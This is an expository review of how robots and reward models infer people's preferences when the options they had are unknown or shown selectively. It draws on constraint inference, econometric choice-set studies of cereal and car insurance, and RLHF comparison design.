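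Researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars, then tried to estimate those tendencies from 125 trips by each driver. The estimates were most accurate for cones, which carry only a small penalty when hit. They were less accurate for parked cars, because in the researchers' model the danger of a crash makes even a biased driver pay attention. The drivers in all these tests were computer programs, and the researchers were estimating attention, not an unknown reward.

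In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked participants to compare pairs of partial paths, as people do when they help train an AI system from human feedback. Changing what participants believed about the system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. For example, a car's short path along a cliff looks better to someone who expects the car to drive perfectly afterwards. Both paths are visible, so the choice set is correct, but the learner can still be wrong about what the person expects each path to lead to.

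A designer can also try to avoid specifying the alternatives. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples paired with known rewards. The network needs no choice set or model of rationality, and it came close to the maximum possible score on an existing benchmark of flawed demonstrations. However, the method assumes that people behave the same way in use as in training. If the training examples all came from students with full use of their hands, the network could infer the wrong reward for someone who can barely move the joystick.

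## Inferring which alternatives were available

If a designer doesn't know what a person could have done, the robot could learn both the choice set and the reward from the person's behaviour. But the same behaviour can fit several combinations of choice set and reward.

### Could not or would not

In the Boltzmann model, an option with reward r adds exp(λr) to the normalising sum. As r falls towards minus infinity, this term shrinks to zero, the same contribution as an unavailable option. Each remaining option therefore has the same probability in both cases, so an observer can't tell from any number of choices whether an option was unavailable or the person would never take it.

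Suppose a person regularly walks to a shop. The route through a courtyard takes 4 minutes, the street takes 6 and the park takes 7. Each minute reduces the reward by one unit, and λ is 1. If all three routes are open and the person cares only about time, the model predicts that they will use the courtyard on 84% of walks. But they never use it, and take the street on 73% of walks and the park on 27%. Either a locked gate or an unlimited dislike of the courtyard would produce exactly these percentages. Even a dislike worth 10 units would lead them to use the courtyard on only about one walk in 4,000.

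While the gate stays locked, a robot guiding the person to the shop doesn't need to know why they didn't go through the courtyard before. Once someone unlocks it, a robot that inferred the locked gate was the reason will lead the person through the courtyard. This saves two minutes if the inference was right, but it is a bad mistake if the person was avoiding a neighbour's dog. The courtyard might also be private, in which case the robot should stay out even when the gate is open, or the person might not know about the route and be glad to hear of it.

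Economists have the same difficulty when they study shoppers. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019) point out in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* that if nobody buys a product, it may be missing from every choice set, or shoppers may always prefer something else.

### Inferring constraints when the reward is known

If the robot already knows that the person cares only about time, dislike can't explain why they avoid the courtyard, so something must have stopped them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this reasoning to infer constraints, which are places, actions or features that a person's path cannot include. Their method has five steps:

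1. Start from a nominal model, which describes the environment and the known reward but leaves out the unknown constraints.
2. Calculate how often a Boltzmann chooser in that model would visit each place, take each action or encounter each feature.
3. Discard every possible constraint that a demonstration violates.
4. From those left, add the constraint that rules out the largest share of the expected behaviour.
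5. Recalculate and repeat until another constraint would barely improve the match with the demonstrations.

Step 4 follows from the Boltzmann formula. With λ absorbed into the reward R, the probability of N demonstrated paths under a set of constraints K is

P(demonstrations | K) = exp(R₁ + … + R_N) / Z(K)ᴺ

where Z(K) is the normalising sum over the paths that K leaves open. The numerator is the same for every K that allows the demonstrations, so the best constraint is the one that shrinks the sum most. Closing the courtyard removes 84% of the sum and makes each observed walk 6.4 times as likely. After three walks, the closed courtyard explains the person's behaviour about 260 times as well as the open one.

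However, if all three walks used the street, assuming that the park was closed too would make them another 2.6 times as likely. The likelihood is always highest when everything that nobody demonstrated is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry limit how much they forbid by adding one small constraint at a time and stopping early.

On a simulated 9 × 9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the method correctly found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden places, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The demonstrators were crossing from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, so they would hardly ever have made that move even if it were allowed. A robot relying on these results to reach the top-left corner would wrongly treat the move as allowed.

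A second test used the recorded paths of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The researchers first learned the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method then detected the obstacle, marking only some of its squares but enough to make the others unlikely to be visited. It also wrongly marked three squares elsewhere.

This design separates the reward from the obstacle well because the researchers learned the reward where they knew nothing was in the way, and inferred the obstacle where they could assume the reward was unchanged. Without an obstacle-free baseline, a designer has to assume a reward, for example that people want the shortest path. Someone who took a longer route because it was pleasant would then appear to have met an obstacle. The method also requires every demonstration to respect every constraint,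 so a single trespass through the courtyard would rule out a locked gate there.

A constraint inferred this way can be a prohibition or a physical limit. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because of its engine. A robot driving a more powerful car should keep to the speed limit but not necessarily the acceleration limit, and the demonstrations don't show which constraint is a prohibition and which is physical.

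### Demonstrators who want different things

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement that the robot know the reward. The method uses several demonstrators with different goals who obey the same constraints, such as drivers with different destinations who all follow the rules of the road.

Lindner and colleagues describe each demonstrator's behaviour by its expected totals on a list of features, and assume that each constraint caps a weighted sum of these totals. If two demonstrators stay within the caps, so does any mixture of their behaviour. Suppose one safe driver averages 4 seconds per trip close to other cars and none above 50 km/h, while another averages none close to other cars and 6 seconds above 50 km/h. A robot that averages 2 seconds close to other cars and 3 seconds above 50 km/h is then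 also safe, whatever the caps are. The robot treats all mixtures of the demonstrations as safe and everything else as off limits. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set is certain to be safe.

Variation among the demonstrators makes this set larger. If they all turn left at a junction, the robot learns little about going straight. People with different goals are restricted by different constraints, so mixtures of their behaviour cover more of what the constraints allow. If the demonstrators are close to optimal and their goals resemble the robot's future tasks, the reward the robot loses by keeping to these mixtures approaches zero as the number of demonstrators grows.

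A simpler method learns one penalty for everyone, but this can fail even when the rewards are known. Suppose a rule lets each driver use the bus lane on half of their trips. Using it is worth 1 unit per trip to one driver and 10 to another, and both use it on exactly half of their trips. A penalty of 1 per trip in the lane could explain the first driver's behavior by making that driver indifferent, but the second driver would then always use the lane. If the penalty were 10, it could explain the second driver's behavior, but the first would never use the lane.

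The researchers tested the method in simulation, with computer programs as the demonstrators. In 10 × 10 grids with limits on visits to certain squares, the method always produced safe behaviour and approached the best safe performance as they added demonstrations. None of the versions of inverse reinforcement learning they tried was safe. At a simulated road junction, they learned constraints from left and right turns and tested them on going straight. The method stayed safe there too, and it performed well with about 200 demonstrations. In some runs, however, the software couldn't find any driving policy inside the safe set, so the car defaulted to waiting at the junction.

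The method keeps the robot safe but doesn't establish why people avoided something. If every demonstrator could have used the courtyard but disliked it, the robot would still treat it as forbidden. The robot would also avoid anything the demonstrators were unable to do. A kitchen robot that learned this way from several wheelchair users would never use the top shelf, even if the users would like their plates there.

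Other recent methods learn constraints with more complicated shapes but still need to be given the reward. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) have the robot generate paths that earn more reward than the demonstrations, on the assumption that such paths must break a constraint somewhere. The robot labels points on these paths as forbidden if they are far from anything a person demonstrated, then trains a neural network to draw the boundary. In four test environments, this was more accurate than the methods they compared it with. But the designer has to choose the distance threshold, and at a threshold of zero nearly everything undemonstrated counts as forbidden. Peng and Billard consider such a setting generally unavoidable, because infinitely many sets of constraints fit the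 same demonstrations.

### Unobserved choice sets in economics

Economists have studied unobserved choice sets since Charles Manski's early work in 1977. A researcher may know which college a student attended but not which others admitted them, or which computer someone bought but not which models they had heard of. McFadden's correction for sampled alternatives doesn't solve this problem.

If people have different choice sets, the share who choose option c is

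P(c) = Σ m(C) · P(c | C)

where m(C) is the share of people with choice set C and the sum runs over all possible sets. The data give the left side, and the researcher wants both quantities on the right. If a brand has a 20% market share, every shopper may consider it and buy it one time in five, or one shopper in five may consider nothing else.

One strategy is to find a variable that changes what is available without changing what people want. Aguiar and Kashaev suggest advertising, which can make shoppers aware of a product, and prices, which can make one unaffordable. If the courtyard gate is open only on weekdays, and the person uses the courtyard on weekdays but never at weekends, the gate is a better explanation than dislike. This assumes that the person's preferences are the same at weekends, when they might be in less of a hurry. Advertising raises a similar problem because it may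 make people like a product as well as notice it. Integrated step selection also relies on separating distance, which affects availability, from habitat, which affects preference.

A second strategy is to observe the same person repeatedly. If every shopper considers the brand with the 20% share and buys it one time in five, fewer than 1% of shoppers will buy it three times in a row. If a fifth of shoppers consider nothing else, 20% will. Aguiar and Kashaev prove that three choices per person can be enough to recover both the choice sets and the preferences, provided that

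- each person's choice set stays the same
- people sometimes choose every option in their set
- a person's choices are independent of one another once the choice set and the recorded characteristics are known
- the different choice sets produce sufficiently distinct patterns of choice.

With three choices per person, the last condition means that the number of choice sets in use can't exceed the number of options. For five brands, at most five of the 31 possible choice sets can be in use. With 11 choices per person, the researchers don't need to limit the number of sets.

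### Cereal brands

Aguiar and Kashaev applied this to breakfast cereal, using three consecutive purchases by each of 47,509 American households from 2016 to 2018. They grouped the cereals into five brands and the households into 34 local markets. They estimated that about 40% of households considered all five brands and about 16% considered only one. About 58% considered Quaker, compared with roughly 80% for each of the other brands.

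The table covers two of the largest markets. It compares each brand's share under the usual assumption that every household considered all five brands with its estimated share among the households that actually considered all five.

| Brand | Market 1, usual assumption | Market 1, estimated | Market 13, usual assumption | Market 13, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Mills | 31.6% | 33.4% | 26.9% | 21.9% |
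| Kellogg | 28.3% | 34.6% | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Store brand | 15.0% | 10.0% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Quaker | 6.9% | 8.8% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Other brands | 18.3% | 13.2% | 16.9% | 49.7% |

Kellogg overtakes General Mills in market 1, and "other brands" goes from fourth place to first in market 13. The estimated response to price also changes in market 1, where a 10% rise in Kellogg's price would reduce its share by about 20% under the usual assumption but only about 11% under the estimated choice sets.

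The rankings changed partly because the usual figures cover every household in the market, while the new ones cover only households that considered all five brands. In market 1, households that considered every brand except Quaker bought "other brands" 65% of the time, so tastes differed considerably between the groups.

The estimated choice sets are also uncertain. In simulations with 2,000 households and five true choice sets, the method found all five in 64% of runs in an easier test and 29% in a harder one. The cereal data average about 1,400 households per market, although the markets in the table are larger. Aguiar and Kashaev do not calculate confidence intervals that allow for errors in the estimated choice sets, leaving this to future work.

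More seriously, the method attributes lasting differences between similar households to their choice sets. Suppose a household considers all five brands every week but likes Kellogg so much that it always buys it. The independence condition does not allow for such a lasting taste within a choice set, so the model would probably classify the household as considering only Kellogg. Strong dislike of the other brands would again look the same as not having them as options. The distinction may not matter for predicting purchases at current prices. It would matter to Quaker, because an advertisement could win over people who have never considered its cereal but would be wasted on people who have tried it and hate it.

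### Bounds instead of point estimates

The third strategy is to accept that the data may not single out one answer. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes an approach in which researchers report every value that fits the data and a few credible assumptions, then show how each further assumption narrows the range.

In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) assume only that each person considered some minimum number of options. If someone considered at least κ of n options, their choice must be among their best n − κ + 1, because they can have missed at most n − κ better ones. For example, someone who considered at least three of five options must have chosen one of their top three. If the minimum is one, any choice fits any preferences, so the data are uninformative.

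They applied this to 111,890 households buying car insurance from an American company. The households chose a deductible (the part of a claim they would pay themselves) of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. Assuming that each household considered at least three of these, the researchers estimated that a household of average risk aversion would pay between $62 and $307, on top of the expected loss of $100, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. A model that filled the choice sets at random gave a much narrower range, $115 to $117, but the data were inconsistent with that model.

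If we also assume that the size of a household's choice set is unrelated to its risk aversion, at least 76% of households must have considered fewer than five options. Part of the evidence is that 15% of households picked the $200 deductible, which was almost never the best choice. The premium fell by the same amount from $100 to $200 as from $200 to $250, so a household willing to accept $100 more risk for that saving should be even more willing to accept $50 more for the same saving again. Picking $200 makes sense for households that hadn't considered $100 or $250, but some may have looked at all five options and chosen badly.

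The distinction matters because errors widen the bounds. The researchers added random variation to each option's value, as the Boltzmann model does. When its standard deviation was 10% of the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles, the range for average risk aversion was essentially unchanged. At 50%, the data could no longer rule out that every household was indifferent to risk. The bounds should also be wide when a robot learns from someone whose hand shakes on the joystick.

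In reward learning, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach. The designer states how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best possible behaviour, and the robot keeps every reward under which no demonstrator falls short by more than the stated amount. Each new demonstrator can only narrow this set, and under some conditions the robot can learn optimal behaviour even if nobody demonstrated anything close to it.

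Kim and colleagues wrote about imperfect demonstrators, but their method could also allow for unavailable options without listing them. Suppose the person who can't reach the top shelf would gain 3 units of reward from having the plates there. The robot will wrongly rule out the person's true reward unless the designer allows for a shortfall of at least 3. The remaining possibilities always include a reward that is the same for every action, so the designer needs another rule for choosing among them.

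### What a reward learner could use

These strategies differ in how easily a robot's designer could satisfy their assumptions.

| Strategy | Main assumption | How a designer might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Infer constraints from a known reward | The reward is right and nobody broke a constraint | Learn the reward first in a place with nothing in the way |
| Compare people with different goals | Everyone faced the same limits | Record people doing different errands in one building |
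| Use a variable that affects only availability | It doesn't also change what people want | Lock and unlock doors on a random schedule |
| Observe repeated choices | The choice set is stable and lasting tastes don't imitate it | Difficult for one person in one setting |
| Report bounds | The person considered some minimum number of options | Show or list a few options before the person chooses |

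Designers have an advantage over economists studying old sales records because they can often change the setting. If they lock the gate at random times, they need not worry that people are in less of a hurry when it is shut. Even when designers can't change the setting, observing the same person in different settings can help. Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, use households' choices in two kinds of car insurance, assuming that each household's attitude to risk is the same in both. Prices vary separately in the two, which lets the researchers recover the distribution of risk preferences without observing which combinations of deductibles each household considered. They also have to assume that, among households with the same type of preferences, what a household considers is unrelated to how risk-averse it is. The corresponding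 assumption would often fail for a robot inferring preferences, since people who love cooking probably know about more kitchen tools.

Asking the person which options they had is simpler still. People can usually say whether a gate was locked or a shelf was too high. They are less reliable about what they failed to notice, and asking about the cheap packet of peanuts would draw their attention to it and change their next choice.

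If the designer can't find out, the robot can keep a probability distribution over choice sets as well as rewards:

P(θ, C | c) ∝ P(c | θ, C) · P(C | θ) · P(θ)

In the peanut example, suppose the robot thinks the shopper is equally likely to have noticed both packets or only the flashy one, whatever their tastes. After the shopper buys the flashy packet once, the robot is 63% confident that they like flashy packaging, compared with 88% if it assumes that they noticed both. If the shopper notices the same packets every time and buys the flashy one ten times in a row, the robot's confidence that they like flashy packaging falls to 56%. Even a shopper who preferred the flashy packet would probably have bought the cheap one at least once in ten trips if they had noticed both, so the robot becomes 88% confident that the shopper never noticed the cheap one. If the shopper had bought the cheap packet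 even once, the robot could be certain that they had noticed it.

These figures depend on the starting probabilities, and where dislike and unavailability predict the same choices, more observations won't correct a bad starting guess. But keeping both explanations lets the robot compare how much the person would lose from each mistake. Suppose someone unlocks the courtyard. If the gate was the only obstacle, taking the street loses the person 2 units of reward. If they dislike the courtyard by 10 units, taking it loses them 8, because the two minutes saved make up for the other 2. The robot should therefore keep to the street unless it is more than 80% confident that the gate was the reason. It can also ask the person.

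## Comparisons in which the options are shown to the chooser

Putting the options in front of a chooser avoids having to guess what they could have chosen. Ecologists do this in controlled feeding trials, where they offer an animal equal amounts of several foods side by side, which comes close to Johnson's equal-basis definition of preference. AI developers do it in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of fitting a language model to people's preferences. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, a person picks the best, and the developers train a reward model to predict such choices. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

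Showing the options seems to solve the problem because the researcher knows the choice set and every option is equally easy to take. Suppose a captive deer is offered equal trays of clover and grass and takes 80% of its food from the clover. It selects clover four times as strongly as grass, so in a field that is 10% clover, its diet should be about 31% clover. If wild deer there eat only 10% clover, a field study would find no preference. The trial suggests that something is keeping them from the clover, such as the distance to it or a lack of cover nearby.

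Economists have made this kind of comparison for people, between choices in surveys and choices in real markets. Slides from the International Health Economics Association, IHEA (2025), quote McFadden's 2017 review, which found a "sharp reliability gradient". Well-designed surveys can forecast about as accurately as data on real purchases if the goods are familiar, fairly simple and similar to things people already buy, but two long answers to a medical question are neither familiar nor simple.

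### Seeing both options but missing the difference

A shopper might look at two packets of peanuts without reading the weights on the back. Both packets are then in the consideration set, but the purchase is not evidence of whether the shopper wants more peanuts.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* models this by letting the rationality parameter λ differ from one pair of options to another. For responses A and B,

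log[P(A)/P(B)] = d + λ · [r(A) − r(B)]

Here r is the reward the person would assign after taking in everything relevant, d is a default tendency, such as favouring whichever response comes first, and λ is small when the important difference is hard to spot. An even split between two responses can therefore mean that they are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few people noticed. The standard Bradley-Terry model assigns the two responses equal reward in both cases.

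Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In an example from the paper, three responses have true rewards of 2 (A), 1 (B) and 0 (C), with no default tendencies.

| Pair | True difference in reward | λ | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

Most people choose the better response in every pair. But if the three pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. B's wins over C raise its fitted reward too much because C's faults are obvious when the two are side by side.

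More choices won't correct the order. The paper's main limit is a lower bound on the number of choices needed to tell which of two responses is better. If the responses truly differ by δ in either direction, keeping the chance of error to 5% takes at least 3.24/(λδ)² choices. That is at least four choices when λδ is 1, 324 when it is 0.1, and 32,400 when it is 0.01. No number of choices is enough when λ is zero.

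This minimum applies even to an analyst who knows λ. An analyst who knows neither λ nor d is worse off, because any set of rewards will fit the observed choices exactly if the defaults are set to match.

The paper looks for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two AI models. If a single reward explains the votes, the log odds around any loop of comparisons add up to zero. In the example above, the log odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no single reward can fit all three comparisons. The analysis excluded ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Inconsistency around loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008).

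The departure from a single reward is real but small, and attention may not be the cause. Pooling votes from different people and prompts can also create loops, as the paper acknowledges. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, where it was not statistically significant, and absent for mathematics. Errors in mathematics can also be hard to spot, so this pattern only weakly supports the attention explanation.

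The second case study used a task with a known right answer. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The slope relating their choices to the true difference, which corresponds to λ, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, as people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Each extra second looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, although people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

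Annotation platforms could easily record response times. But the bars had no hidden defects, so the study can't show whether response times would reveal a large difference that people had missed. Someone who overlooks a subtle error may answer quickly and confidently.

Abaluck, Compiani and Zhang (2025), in *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models*, set out further assumptions under which choices identify preferences even when shoppers don't know every attribute of the goods. In a laboratory experiment, they successfully forecast the average response to new information. In data from the travel site Expedia, their method picked out the attribute that was not immediately visible in the search results.

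### Menus that depend on the chooser

The options people see may depend on what they like, even if they examine every option carefully. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, call this *choice set confounding*. The analyst here knows which options each person was shown but not why they were shown those options, whereas the economists had to infer which cereals a household considered.

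In their example, one-quarter of the population are cat people and three-quarters are dog people. Cat people choose a dog 25% of the time and dog people 75% of the time, whether or not fish are available. Three-quarters of cat people see a menu of cats and dogs, and the rest see cats, dogs and fish. For dog people, the proportions are reversed. People then choose dogs 50% of the time from the menu without fish and 70% of the time from the menu with fish. An analyst would conclude that fish make dogs more appealing, but if everyone saw the same menu, people would choose dogs 62.5% of the time with or without fish.

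A similar pattern appears in a survey of how San Francisco residents travel to work. Of the people who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72% drove alone, compared with 83% of those who could also cycle. If the options people had were unrelated to their preferences, and being able to cycle didn't affect how they felt about driving, adding an option could not raise the share who drove alone.

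The survey's analysts had assigned the menus based on respondents' circumstances. For example, they counted walking as an option only for trips under four miles, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household. When Tomlinson and colleagues accounted for respondents' characteristics, the apparent effect of the menu on preferences was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). They found the same for shopping trips (p = 0.36). Confounding is therefore the more likely explanation, although a p-value of 0.08 does not rule out a real effect.

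They propose several corrections:

- **Weighting** counts each choice in inverse proportion to the probability that such a person would see that menu. In the pet example, each choice by a dog person from the menu without fish counts three times as much as a cat person's, which restores the figure of 62.5%. The recorded characteristics must capture everything that links people to their menus, and every menu must have some chance of reaching every kind of person.
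- **Regression** includes the person's characteristics in the reward. These must capture everything about the person that affects the choice, which is usually harder.
- **Combining the two** works if the conditions for either are met, but makes the estimates noisier.
- **Clustering** groups people by the menus they saw and fits a separate model to each group. It needs no personal characteristics, but it assumes that similar menus indicate similar tastes and makes predictions only for people already in the data.

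In the Expedia data, weighting made high prices appear to deter people much less. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that Expedia was already showing people hotels that suited them, so they could simply choose the cheapest. This is plausible, but the researchers couldn't check the corrected estimates against real choices because nobody knows what the same people would have booked from a random list of hotels.

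An AI assistant could create the same problem for itself. If it learns that someone likes short answers and then offers them only pairs of short answers, their later choices will contain little evidence about length. If those choices are pooled with other people's, they could also make other differences between short answers look more important than they are.

### Where the responses come from

In RLHF, the options shown to annotators depend on the model that writes the responses. When annotators disagree, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons, with a separate reward for each response, ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives are common, so near-duplicates can distort it.

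The result also applies to the three responses in the attention example. B beats C by much more than A does, so B gains when C is common. The model ranks B first if C makes up more than about 26% of the responses drawn for comparison, and A first if C is rarer, even though people's judgements of each pair are the same in both cases.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs a more extreme case, a long list of alternatives in which nearly all comparisons are between neighbours. As the list grows, people's average utility from the alternative with the highest learned reward approaches zero, although another alternative would give them one-third. A bad choice of pairs can therefore lead to an alternative that is worse than another by an arbitrarily large factor, but the list was built to produce that result.

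According to *DCRM* (2025), some developers take both responses in a pair from one model, while others take them from different models and may always label the stronger model's response as preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, warns that if the rejected responses are all obviously bad, the reward model may learn about format or when to refuse but not about subtle truthfulness. If the two responses are too similar, people's choices become noisy and expensive to collect.

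The right pairs to compare also change during training. Developers usually collect comparisons of responses from the starting model, but the model then learns to write differently, and the reward model has to score responses unlike those people compared. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited comparisons from the starting model may not make the reward model accurate on these later responses. A reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly will fit them best on the kinds of responses they compared, just as the single coefficient for energy in the fish example depended on which foods were included.

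Their remedy is importance weighting, as in inverse reinforcement learning. If π₁ is the starting model and π₂ the current one, a comparison between responses a and b gets the weight

[π₂(a) · π₂(b)] / [π₁(a) · π₁(b)]

so pairs that the current model would be likely to write count for more. The developers retrain the reward model with these weights, train the language model further, and repeat. They don't need to collect any new judgements.

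On a summarisation task with a small language model, the full method's final summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% under standard training, as judged by a larger reward model instead of humans. However, the researchers had also changed a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. In a separate single run, changing only the penalty raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the penalty. To stop a few pairs from dominating, they also raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. The rise from 62.9% to 73.6% is therefore weaker evidence for the weighting than it appears.

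Two other results support this conclusion. *CroCo* (2026) used direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model, and found that training a model on pairs written by a different model improved its scores by at most 1.7 points, while training on its own responses improved them much more. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that performance dropped significantly when the reward model had a different base model or different training prompts from the language model it was guiding.

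### Options that aren't on the menu

A person choosing between two responses, products or trips may also compare them with something the researcher didn't offer. This may not matter much if the person has to pick one of the two, but if they can answer "neither", whether they do so can depend partly on the option that wasn't offered.

If the chooser can answer "neither", the researcher can estimate how each option compares with rejecting both, which isn't possible when the chooser must pick one. A designer often needs to know this before a robot acts.

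But people differ in what they mean by "neither". Suppose a survey offers someone a visit to museum A, worth 1 to them, or museum B, worth 0. Staying at home is also worth 0 to them, but they know of a free gallery worth 2. With λ at 1, they will answer "neither" 69% of the time. A researcher who takes "neither" to mean staying at home will estimate that staying at home is worth 2.1, and conclude that the person prefers it to visiting museum A. The comparison between the museums is unaffected, since the person still picks A 2.7 times as often as B.

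In *Test of Choice Set Misspecification for Discrete Models of Consumer Choice*, DeShazo, Cameron and Saenz developed a test for substitutes wrongly treated as part of the "none" answer. The researcher needs a list of the possible substitutes but doesn't have to know which one each person would take. In a later study, *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences*, they compared rival models of survey answers and concluded that overlooking real substitutes can noticeably bias estimates of how much people would benefit from an option.

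Comparisons between listed options are less reliable when people's tastes differ. Campbell (2026), in *The Choice Set Matters*, shows that if the model is correctly specified and everyone has the same tastes, leaving out products shifts the value of all the remaining ones by the same amount, so a separate constant for each market can absorb the error. If tastes vary, the shift differs from person to person, so these constants cannot absorb it.

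Campbell illustrates this with simulated cereal sales in which richer people are less sensitive to price, with an effect of +13.96. A speciality shop sells sweeter versions of every cereal, but only in richer markets, and the analyst counts purchases from the shop as buying nothing. The estimated effect is then −2.36, so richer people appear more sensitive to price. Campbell invented the shop to show that such a reversal is possible, so the simulation doesn't measure how often it happens.

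An annotator who answers "neither" when comparing two language model responses might think both are wrong, prefer to ask a doctor, or be unable to judge. Developers could offer these as separate answers, or ask what the person would do instead. People may also doubt the options as described. *Scenario adjustment in stated preference research* examined a survey about programmes to reduce health risks and found that respondents may assume a programme would work differently in their own case. Respondents who assume this are choosing among options that only they know about.

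### Choosing which questions to ask

A robot can also choose its questions to learn more from each answer. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start with a person who has demonstrated a task but neglected part of it, for example by carrying coffee carefully past a laptop without watching how close the coffee came to someone nearby. An earlier method sorts the task's features into those the person demonstrated well, those they neglected and those that don't matter. The robot keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes weights near zero for the third.

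The robot then picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. The two trajectories usually differ in the neglected features, because the robot is most uncertain about those. It can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

The researchers measured the true reward of the robot's highest-ranked trajectories, scaled by the range of rewards in the test set. In simulations of two tasks, the revised starting beliefs improved this measure by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard query selection. The largest improvement was 30.8%, for one combination of neglected features after four questions.

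In a study with 12 people, the revised beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and using both improved it more. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether it could identify them itself. They also told participants what the robot should do, such as keep the mug upright and stay away from the laptop. The study thus measured how well the robot recovered assigned goals, and people may be less consistent about their own goals.

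*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* identifies a weakness in query selection, which can't make up for poor attention if it leaves that attention unchanged. The explanations address this weakness by telling people where to look, which may raise λ for the feature that matters. However, they also change the question. Someone told to consider only the distance to a person can show which distance they prefer, but not how much spilled coffee they would accept for an extra ten centimetres. In simulations with one neglected feature, robots that gave explanations improved at first and then got worse as they asked more questions, because the answers gave no information about such trade-offs. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

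The robot still chooses pairs from a set of trajectories that the researchers generated in advance, and it models what the person wants as a weighted sum of listed features. If all of these trajectories pass the person at the same speed, the answers can't reveal a preference about speed, just as choices couldn't reveal a preference about the carpet when every route crossed it.

Safety can further limit the options shown. Merker and colleagues showed participants simulated movements because carrying out arbitrary ones on a real robot would be dangerous. A safety filter would have made real movements possible, but participants would then have seen only acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues cite work finding that reward models trained on such data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.
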